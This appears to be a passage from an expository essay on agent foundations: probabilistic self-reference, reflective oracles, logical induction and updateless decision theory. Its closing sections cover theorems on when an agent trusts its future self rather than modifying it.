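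- If P(G) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that the value lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. Every value below 0.5 fails this way.
- If P(G) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that the value lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Every value above 0.5 fails this way.
- If P(G) is 0.5, the agent is certain that the value lies within any interval around 0.5, however narrow. None of these intervals settles whether the value is below 0.5, so the agent can give that question probability 0.5, as it must.

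*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the same result for a liar sentence with a threshold of 30%. The agent thinks there is about a 30% chance that the probability it gives the sentence is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. The principle would be inconsistent with "≤" in place of "<", because the agent would be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.5 and therefore that G is false.

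Degrees of belief help less with the truth-teller. Let H be equivalent to "my probability for H is above 0.5". The values 0, 0.5 and 1 all satisfy the principle, and it favours none of them. If endorsement also came in degrees, the self-defeating goal g4 would get 0.5, but the degree for the self-certifying goal g3 would still be arbitrary.

### A fixed point without stages

The liar sentence G alone shows how the existence proof works. Suppose P(G) is x, and someone is certain of every correct interval statement about x. They should give G probability 1 if x is below 0.5 and probability 0 if x is above 0.5. If x is exactly 0.5, the interval statements don't settle whether G is true, so any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. On a graph of this probability against x, the values allowed at 0.5 form a vertical line, which includes the point where the probability equals x. Without that line,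 the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without ever equalling x.

The full proof treats all sentences at once. Take the set of all coherent probability functions, and for each function P, let F(P) be the set of coherent functions that are certain of every correct interval statement about P. F(P) always has a member, because one can interpret the symbol "P" as P itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a P that belongs to F(P), and this P obeys the reflection principle. The theorem requires F to satisfy a continuity condition, which holds because the inequalities are strict. If a sequence of functions approaches P, and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then the later functions in the sequence also assign φ a probability strictly between a and b. With non-strict inequalities, this could fail when P(φ) is exactly a.

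This kind of fixed point differs from Kripke's. His construction starts with no verdicts, and the facts settle each grounded sentence at some stage. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some mutually consistent set of numbers exists. It involves no starting point or order of evaluation, and it doesn't explain why a given sentence gets its number.

The proof also gives no method for finding the probabilities, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. No program could compute them exactly, because the 2013 agent has coherent probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that such probabilities are never computable. Some coherent functions are *limit-computable*, which means a program can output a series of guesses that converges on the right value. But nobody can tell how close the current guess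 is, and Mercier and colleagues think this makes such probabilities useless to finite reasoners.

### An old trade-off on a smaller scale

The reflection principle runs only from the agent's actual probability to its beliefs about that probability. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that this looks like older theories of truth that keep only half of the T-schema. Theories that keep "if φ, then φ is true" tend to have gluts, where a sentence and its negation both count as true, while those that keep "if φ is true, then φ" tend to have gaps. The commenter also asked whether the principle might be trivial, since an agent could apparently satisfy it by being certain of every interval statement.

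One of the paper's authors replied that coherence rules this out, because an agent cannot be certain both that P(φ) is above 0.5 and that it is below. Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies in that range, since otherwise the agent would be certain that it lies outside. The remaining mismatch between "<" and "≤" means the agent can say "within 0.00001 of 70%" but not "exactly 70%". The author compared this to programmers, who never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. The commenter accepted this and noted that the agent will make slightly more "<" claims than are true. The author added that it will make slightly fewer "≤" claims than are true.

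The resemblance is therefore real, but the gap is now smaller than any positive fraction, though it can still matter. Let E be equivalent to "my probability for E is below 1". If P(E) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of E, which is a contradiction. P(E) is therefore 1, which makes E false. The agent is certain of E, so it is also certain that it is not certain of E.

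Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, uses E to show that the 2013 agent violates the *Gaifman condition*, which requires the probability of "some number has property A" to be the limit of the probabilities of "0 has A", "0 or 1 has A", and so on. The agent is certain that P(E) falls short of 1 by at least 1/n for some number n, but for each particular n, it is certain that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n. This closely resembles the ω-inconsistency of the Friedman–Sheard theory. Hannes Leitgeb's 2012 revision theory of probability also violates the condition.

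Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent function over arithmetic that satisfies the condition must give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood 0. By Tarski's theorem, such a function cannot be defined in arithmetic, so it cannot be computed either.

### Löb's theorem for certainties

Read the soundness schema as "if I am certain of φ, then φ". The reflection principle gives every instance of it probability 1:

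- If P(φ) is 1, the agent is certain of φ, so it is certain of the conditional too.
- If P(φ) is below 1, the agent is certain that it is below 1. It is therefore certain that the "if" clause is false, which makes the conditional trivially true.

Löb's theorem would imply that a proof-based agent in this position is certain of everything. That does not happen here, because Löb's proof needs the step from being certain of φ to being certain that one is certain of φ, and E is a counterexample to that step. The proof also fails for a lower standard such as "my probability for φ is above 0.9". The agent's beliefs about its own probabilities meet that standard, but a consequence of beliefs that meet it may not. If φ and "if φ then ψ" each have probability 0.91, ψ may have a probability of only 0.82.

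This is much more self-trust than any consistent theory can have in its own proofs, but the agent has it only one sentence at a time. Suppose the agent were also certain that the reflection principle holds as a general law and that its probabilities are coherent. It is already certain that P(E) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it would be certain that it is certain of this, and hence that it is certain of E. So it would be certain both that P(E) is 1 and that P(E) is below 1.

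Gödel's theorem still limits formal theories *about* probabilities. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) raises the hope that a theory could consistently state that everything it proves has probability 1, since probability 1 does not entail truth. But if the theory also proves that "0 = 1" has probability 0, it can prove that it does not prove "0 = 1", and therefore that it is consistent. It can safely state that everything a weaker theory proves has probability 1, but this brings back the hierarchy of theories.

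Yudkowsky warns that the result does not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. This much self-trust could also bring back the procrastination paradox.

A comment under the post describes a further problem. Action A yields 10 if a certain liar sentence is false and 0 if it is true, and action B always yields 5. The liar's threshold is 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and the expected value of A is 9. But if the agent is certain that it will take B, then taking A has probability 0, and the principle does not constrain the liar's probability *given* that the agent takes A. The agent may believe that this conditional probability is above 0.5, in which case A looks worse than B and the agent takes B, as it was certain it would.

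### Must a rational agent be incoherent?

If a rational agent always knows its own probabilities exactly, it is certain that P(G) is at least 0.5 when that is true, and certain that P(G) is below 0.5 when that is true. This exact self-knowledge contradicts coherence, as it did for the "≤" version of the principle. The usual response is to give up exact self-knowledge. In 2013, Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion from G, arguing that we should give up coherence instead, and that the standard arguments for coherence no longer support it once sentences like G are available.

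One of those arguments concerns accuracy. Charge the agent the square of the distance between each probability and the truth, where true is 1 and false is 0. For ordinary sentences, every incoherent set of probabilities does worse than some coherent set whatever the facts are. For G, the facts depend on the agent's own probability:

| P(G) | P(not G) | Is G true? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
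| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The second row is the best a coherent agent can do. The third row is the best possible, but it is incoherent because its two probabilities add up to 1.5.

Arguments from betting have a similar problem. Normally, only incoherent agents will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker who knows P(G) also knows whether G is true, so they can win at least half the stake from any agent, coherent or not, whatever its value of P(G).

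Campbell-Moore argues that G cannot be dismissed, for much the same reason that Kripke refused to ban liar sentences. In her example, a candidate called Smith says he has little confidence in any statement the next Prime Minister makes today. Smith does not know that he will win, so he does not know that his remark applies to itself. A hierarchy of probability functions or a probability operator would exclude such cases, but neither can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some degrees of belief strictly between 0 and 1", because that sentence generalises over everything Billy believes.

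### Probabilities with a range

Campbell-Moore's own theory combines Kripke's stages with possible worlds. Each world has weights showing how likely the agent in that world considers each world to be. In her example, an urn holds equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. Suppose the ball is blue. The first stage settles the ball's colour in each world. The second settles that the agent's probability for "blue" is 1/2, since the blue and red worlds each have half the weight. The third settles that the agent is certain that this probability is 1/2.

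If a sentence is undecided in some worlds, its probability is a range. Suppose the agent considers three worlds equally likely, and φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Then "P(φ) is at least 0.3" is true and "P(φ) is at least 0.7" is false, but "P(φ) is at least 0.5" is undecided until φ is settled in the third world. In the least fixed point, G is undecided in every world, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1.

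Campbell-Moore then closes off the fixed point, as Kripke suggested for truth, and this makes the wording of introspection important. "P(G) is at least 0.5" now counts as false because it was undecided. If introspection says "if P(φ) is not at least 0.5, the agent is certain that it is not", it fails for G, since the agent is certain of nothing about G. Her version reads:

if "P(φ) is not at least 0.5" is *true*, then the agent is certain that P(φ) is not at least 0.5

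The truth predicate applies only to sentences that the fixed point makes true, so this version requires nothing for G. This version holds for every sentence as long as the agent is certain of the weights that represent its own beliefs. She takes the idea from Johannes Stern, who argued that the truth predicate, not notions like necessity, should be used to move between a sentence and its name. The plain version also depends on which stage the evaluation has reached, which has nothing to do with how well the agent knows itself.

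This answers Caie by showing that the two ideals are compatible when carefully stated. But a critic could say that the ideal of coherence has become weaker too, because the lower end of the range for "G or not G" is 0, while classical probability gives it 1. Nothing changes for grounded sentences, which are the ones an agent mostly uses. Her agent, unlike the 2013 one, can satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition for ranges if the weights on the worlds add up properly over infinite collections. The theory has no conditional probabilities yet, so it is not ready for an agent that learns from evidence.

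### Oracles that toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, move from sentences to programs. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation run forever, because each simulates the other simulating it. Suppose instead that both can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle is *reflective* if it meets these conditions for every program that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, including programs that consult the oracle themselves:

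- if the probability is greater than p, it answers yes;
- if the probability is less than p, it answers no;
- if the probability equals p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask an oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A deterministic oracle would be wrong about this program. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and the third condition applies. The probability is 0.5, as it was for G, but here it describes how the program behaves and not just what an agent believes. If the delivery agent judged g4 this way, it would endorse g4 half the times it considered it.

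An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem shows that reflective oracles exist. An agent can use one to choose between two actions by asking whether the second has the higher expected utility. When several agents do this, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Reflective oracles therefore settle the game that revision could not, in which one agent wants to meet another that wants to avoid it. Each agent picks a door at random.

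A reflective oracle also replaces a hierarchy in *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that combines the forecasts of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that no ordinary program can compute the method's forecasts, although a program can approach them in the limit. Programs with a strong enough deterministic oracle can compute them, but these programs form a larger class, and the oracle is not enough to compute the forecasts of the best predictor for that class. Programs with a reflective oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for their own class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related "reflective universal inductor" exists, also by finding a fixed point, since the predictor depends on an oracle that has to report what the predictor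 would compute.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as a promising basis for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to maximise reward. One could stop an approximation at any time, and its answers would improve the longer it ran. But the ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

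*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) identifies a problem that seems more serious to me. All the players must use the *same* reflective oracle, and it is hard to see what would justify this. If two agents want to arrive at the same door, one oracle may lead them both to choose the left door, and another may lead them both to choose the right. Agents with different oracles could each be perfectly consistent and still choose different doors.

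### Beliefs as prices

*Logical induction* is a method that a program can carry out, although very slowly. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) start from a problem with coherence itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners are uncertain about such things until they do the calculation.

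Their agent revises its probabilities every day while a slow process supplies it with theorems. On day n it gives the sentence φ the probability Pₙ(φ), which one can treat as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a program can write down the trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

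The construction combines all efficient traders into one firm and then sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the simpler relative of Kakutani's. Each day the firm trades in only finitely many sentences, so the agent can find good enough prices by trying one list of fractions after another. The search avoids the problem with the 2013 proof because each day's prices need only be approximately right and don't have to be coherent until the limit.

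Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions, so a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. This requirement also stops the bookmaker who could always win on G. Let χₙ be equivalent to "on day n, my probability for χₙ is below 0.8". A bookmaker who could buy at any price below 0.8 and sell at exactly 0.8 would always profit. But a continuous trader must switch from buying to selling gradually, so at some price it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) converges to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can exploit which side of 0.8 it falls on.

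The same criterion gives an agent approximate knowledge of its own beliefs. If its probabilities follow a pattern that an efficient program can describe, the agent learns to recognise the pattern, with an error that shrinks to zero.

A logical inductor also learns a limited trust in its own axioms. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes confident that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. It comes to trust ZFC in the same way, if ZFC is consistent. Yet its probability for the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method with coherent limiting beliefs could always become certain of a general claim after seeing all its instances.

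### Deferring to a later self

What does a logical inductor think of its future opinions? Its probability for φ today is roughly the probability it expects to have later, so it never predicts that it will change its mind in a particular direction. The main self-trust theorem goes further and needs some notation:

- f(n) is a day later than n, given by a function that a program can compute in a time bounded by a power of f(n).
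- φₙ is a sentence, δₙ a positive fraction and pₙ a probability. Efficient programs list the sentences and the fractions, and an efficient rule may set pₙ using the prices so far.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind(x > p) is 0 if x is at most p and 1 if x is more than p + δₙ. In between it rises in a straight line.
- Eₙ is what the agent expects a quantity to be, judging on day n.
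- A ≳ B means that any amount by which A falls short of B shrinks to zero as n grows.

The theorem states:

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ]

Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right shows roughly that, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p, the agent now gives φ a probability of at least about p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the present agent only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

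The theorem would be false if it used a sharp cut-off instead of the sloping function Ind. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "on day f(n), my probability for φₙ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is at least 0.5, φₙ is false, so the present agent should disagree with its later self. It does so when told that the later probability is exactly 0.5, but when told only that this probability is extremely close to 0.5, it answers "about 0.5". The agent therefore generally defers to its later self but can still do better on paradoxical sentences.

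Time partly plays the role that levels play in Tarski's hierarchy. On day n the agent cannot tell whether χₙ is true, but on a later day it can look up the old price and settle the question, much as the liar sentence of a lower language can be settled in a higher one. Perlis had suggested that real reflection works like this. But the agent uses one language throughout, and on any day it can form sentences about its past, present and future beliefs. In the hierarchy of theories, each successor must also be weaker than the agent that approves it, whereas a logical inductor defers to a later self that has seen more theorems and had longer to think, and the sequence of later selves never has to end.

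This substitution has two limitations. The theorem concerns particular later days, but no later day is guaranteed to settle a sentence about the agent's beliefs in the limit. Also, all these guarantees are about what happens eventually, so they set no useful bound on how wrong the agent might be on the day it decides whether to install a successor.

Levine still presents logical induction as one answer to uncertainty about mathematics. Kusum's reflective predictor improves on its calibration, meaning that events forecast at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. For logical inductors, the general theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning towards zero, and convergence requires timely feedback. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor's average error converges to zero on every sequence of observations, provided that forecasts in the relevant range keep occurring. If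 the predictor were persistently biased, a program could correct its forecasts and outperform it by an ever-growing margin. But that program would belong to the predictor's own class, and no member of the class can beat the predictor by more than a fixed amount. However, the predictor sees each outcome before making its next forecast, and it needs a reflective oracle, while a logical inductor is an ordinary program.

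## Self-trust in agents that maximise expected utility

A logical inductor can defer to its later beliefs, but an agent deciding whether to rewrite its successor also has to compare the results it expects from each option. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such an agent would trust its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch such proofs for agents that maximise expected utility.

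They define a *trustor* as trusting a *trustee* if the trustor does not prefer to modify the trustee when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent might leave its successor's route planner alone and still want to change its speed limit. The trustor needs no opinion about whether the trustee's theory is sound, and it still counts as trusting if it is indifferent between modifying the trustee and leaving it alone.

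### Deciding as if one had committed in advance

The two standard decision theories, causal and evidential, fail this test in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that follows either theory refuses. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. At that point, it therefore has a reason to rewrite its later self to pay.

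*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) removes that reason by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent judges its options by its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Write E for expected value under the prior and u for the agent's utility. The theory has two versions:

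- UDT 1.0: on seeing o, take the action a with the highest E(u | I do a when I see o).
- UDT 1.1: adopt the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

A *policy* assigns an action to every possible observation. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in one calculation, whereas UDT 1.0 makes a separate calculation for each observation.

Both definitions are circular, because the agent's decision depends on expectations that mention that decision. Demski and colleagues resolve the circularity with *quines*, programs that can reproduce their own source code, which use much the same trick as the diagonal lemma. The agent has a symbol for its own policy in the language it uses for everything else, so it needs no higher level to talk about its choices. But it must be unsure what it will do. If it already knew that it would refuse to pay, "I pay" would contradict what it knew, and it could not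 sensibly work out what would follow from paying.

### Two buttons

An agent that chooses one action at a time can do badly. Suppose someone asks a UDT 1.0 agent to choose between a red button and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it assigns to its other choice being red, and suppose its present choice does not affect q.

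| Present choice | Other choice is red | Other choice is green | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $0 | 5q |
| Green | $0 | $10 | 10(1 − q) |

Red is better when 5q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q > 2/3. If q is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent that starts with this opinion on both occasions presses red twice, gets $5, and has predicted itself correctly. A more optimistic agent, with q below 2/3, presses green twice and is also right. The agent's opinion of itself determines the outcome, much as its endorsement did for the self-certifying goal g3.

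UDT 1.1 avoids the trap by comparing the policies directly and choosing green both times. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if nobody told it which attempt this was, because the two occasions would then count as a single decision. The trap can also arise without erasing memories. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. The threshold is again 2/3. A comment under *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* quotes Dai's explanation of the flaw, which is that he had implicitly assumed that finding the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy.

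An agent in this trap has a good reason to modify itself. If at the first choice it can press green and install a patch that forces its later self to press green, doing both is worth $10, while pressing red is worth at most $5. Any theorem about self-trust in UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that the agent isn't facing a coordination problem like this.

### Three theorems

Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. If a robot can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to. Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. For example, the effective version of "install a patch that makes me go north this evening" is "pretend to install the patch, and go north this evening".

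The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes *Policy Fairness*, which says that a policy and its effective version have the same expected utility. Utility can depend on what an agent does, but not on details of its implementation such as the programming language. UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective version is always just as good. The proof is short because UDT 1.1 fixes every action in advance with one calculation, so it needs hardly any trust. Fixing actions in advance conflicts with the Vingean principle that trust must not depend on predicting the successor.

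The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0 and adds the assumption of *Policy Coordination*, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its actions, judged singly, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the original. Policy Coordination then implies that each action in the effective version is at least as good as the one the agent actually takes, so no self-modifying action can be strictly better than all the others. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination bold and unjustifiable. It amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which an account of self-trust ought to explain.

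The third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0, that it does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, but from five narrower assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one other decision, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a later decision is worth the same as pretending to force it, given that the later self makes that decision anyway.
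- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: take the best pair of actions for two decisions. The agent expects at least as much from "the second action is whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it does from the best pair itself. ("Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value.)
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the best second action judged by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that whatever it does will be what the UDT 1.0 rule selects.

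We can apply the proof to the delivery agent. In the morning, it can pack light, pack heavy, or install a patch that forces its evening self to take the north route. The table gives its expected utility for each pair of actions.

| Morning action | Evening: north | Evening: south |
|---|---|---|
| Pack light | 10 | 6 |
| Pack heavy | 7 | 5 |
| Pretend to install the patch | 9 | 5 |

1. Installing the patch is worth 9, the same as pretending to install it and then going north (Fine-Grained Fairness).
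2. That is no more than the value of the best harmless morning action combined with going north, which is 10.
3. That in turn is no more than the value of the best pair, which is also 10.
4. The best pair is worth no more than the best harmless morning action given that "the evening self takes whichever action belongs to the best pair" (Faith in Joint Argmax).
5. The agent is certain that this is also the action its UDT 1.0 rule will rank highest in the evening (Action Coordination), so it can replace the condition with "the evening self takes whichever action the rule selects".
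6. It is already certain that its evening self will do that (Knowledge of Decision Procedure). The condition therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best harmless morning action, with the evening self left alone.

Installing the patch is therefore no better than packing light and leaving the evening self to decide. From step 4 on, the agent describes the evening action only by the rule that produces it, no longer as "north". It can trust its evening self because of the rule, without having to know which route the rule will select.

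### What the third theorem takes for granted

Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose the agent has not worked out which route its evening self will choose and gives each an even chance. It then values packing light at (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The patch is still worth 9 because it specifies the route, so the agent installs it. But its evening self would have gone north anyway, so packing light would have been worth 10. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to know in the morning that its evening choice will be worth 10, without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

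The assumption also requires only that the agent's estimate be high enough. An agent that wildly overrates its later choices easily satisfies it, and would leave its evening self alone even if that self were a poor judge of routes. The theorem is about what the agent prefers. The agent's confidence may still be unwarranted, because none of the five assumptions guarantees that its estimates are accurate.

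The Limited Self-Modification assumption excludes most of the changes that made self-modification worrying, such as replacing the decision rule, the prior or the utility function, because these would alter many decisions at once. Demski and colleagues expect that the assumption can be weakened considerably, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent modification was good, because the consequences never end. The formal set-up also assumes that every modification is certain to work, and that modifications never undo each other in an endless loop.

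Action Coordination rules out the two-button case when q is high, because red is then the better choice on its own but green belongs to the best pair. An earlier variant of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, required the stronger condition that learning what the agent does on one occasion never changes its best choice on another. Fairness excludes some situations that an artificial agent could meet. For example, a trading partner that deals only with exact copies of its own program rewards an agent for its code rather than its behaviour. An agent could gain by rewriting itself when it faces such a partner.

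The proof also nests expectations inside other expectations, because the agent must have beliefs about which action its own expectations favour. The 2013 work on probabilistic reflection provides a consistent theory of such beliefs, and Demski and colleagues suggest rebuilding the proof inside it. That might be difficult, because two of the five assumptions require the agent to be certain which action its expectations favour, and an agent that knows its own probabilities only to within narrow intervals may be unable to tell when two actions are exactly tied. The agent could instead represent itself using reflective oracles, but *Seeking Collaborators* points out that they let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, which again conflicts with the Vingean principle.

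### What its authors think is missing

Demski and colleagues present their theorems as mathematical sketches and say that such results are still far from giving significant practical advice. They attribute the problems with both nested expectations and Faith in Joint Argmax to *computational uncertainty*, meaning that a real agent has not yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows. The theory has had this gap from its start in Dai's 2009 post, which assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the agent with beliefs about the consequences of its choices.

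Logical induction is the obvious candidate for that subroutine, but it fits badly with UDT because an updateless agent keeps acting on its prior, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to commit to its early beliefs only where doing so has some advantage. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses.

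- If Omega predicts what the agent would have done *after seeing those same practice tosses*, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11.
- If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see and pay.

So an agent using UDT 1.1 learns from evidence exactly when Omega takes that evidence into account in its prediction. An agent that treated the results of its own calculations the same way could recover from a bad start.

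It is hard to say what counts as an observation, though, when the agent has only thought for longer. Demski and colleagues propose treating its entire state of belief as the observation. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat adds prices for these long sentences so that each day's change of opinion becomes an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this construction and a few further conditions would yield a more realistic theorem. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good, and the attempt produced no theorem about self-trust.

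The follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* relaxes one of the restrictions. Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement (*Understanding Trust project update*, 2026). Instead of having a special class of self-modifying actions that are certain to work, it gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting the separate instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski has since given the search for a perfect decision theory lower priority. MATS's profile *Abram Demski* describes a project that drops updatelessness and uses two logical inductors, one representing human science and the other progress in AI, to study when the first should trust the second.

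### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned 2026 manuscript, tries to replace the third theorem's omniscience with learning. It is on a notes website and has no published version, so its longer proofs deserve some caution, but its first result is easy to check. Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, meaning that the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε. Then a self-modifying action can look better than the best harmless one by at most ε, because the proof uses the assumption only once, at step 4. The delivery agent undervalued its evening choice by 2, and the patch looked better by 1, which is within this bound.

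To make ε shrink, the manuscript next uses a type of agent from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). This agent does not know all the consequences of its beliefs. It considers hypotheses that each specify an action and a predicted reward, tests every efficiently computable one infinitely often, and follows those whose actions deliver the predicted reward. If the delivery agent faces the same pair of decisions every day, and each pair of actions has a steady average reward, its own average reward should approach that of the best pair. The manuscript argues that the agent's average preference for modifying itself then falls to zero.

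An average error can approach zero while serious errors continue. Suppose the agent badly undervalues its later self only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By day 1,024 it has done so 11 times, on about 1% of the days. That percentage keeps falling, but the errors never stop. They hardly matter when the agent is choosing a route, but they would matter a great deal if it were making a permanent change to itself, because the effects of a single bad day would last. The manuscript keeps Limited Self-Modification, so it does not deal with such changes.

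Learning also doesn't secure Action Coordination, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* offers several ways to fill the gap:

| Version | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | what the agent does on one occasion is no evidence about what it does on the other, and one harmless action is best whatever the other decision is | excludes many problems in which the decisions interact |
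| Bounded optimality | the agent's chosen action is best whatever the other decision is | the agent may settle for less than the best overall result |
| Exploration | the agent commits to trying every pair of harmless actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely | works only if the agent faces the decisions again and again |

The first two versions also assume that the action with the highest true value is never a self-modifying one. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the theorem then shows only that the agent's estimates eventually become accurate. The exploration version doesn't need this assumption and seems the most promising of the three. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it also lets the agent learn what a patch is worth without modifying itself. The agent can pretend to install the patch, then freely make the same later decision it would have made with the patch installed.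 But the agent must be able to survive its experiments, and a delivery agent that has to try every action infinitely often will eventually try one that destroys its van.

The manuscript also claims that an agent can rely on its estimates without a hierarchy of beliefs about them. The agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate. This requires only the estimate itself, so the agent doesn't need a belief that its estimates are good, a further belief about that belief, and so on.

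This is right about acting, since a thermostat can switch on the heating without any estimate of its thermometer's accuracy, but it leaves out part of what trust involves. The agent's estimate of what happens if it leaves its later self alone still depends on how likely it thinks that self is to choose well, and the manuscript's own proof includes the agent's probabilities for statements about its own rule. The argument avoids only further levels above these, by evaluating both modifying and not modifying with the estimates the agent has on the same day. The later self therefore never appears as a reasoner that has learned more in the meantime, although an agent usually delegates a decision because it expects its successor to know more. A successor with its own estimates would introduce a second evaluation of the options, and the manuscript lists that case as an open question.

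### One utility function on both sides

In the third theorem, the agent and its later self use the same language, rule and prior, and neither has to be weaker than the other. An agent that reasons in T₅, by contrast, could approve only a successor that reasons in T₄. Given its assumptions, the theorem therefore establishes that an agent can trust its own way of making decisions while reasoning on a single level.

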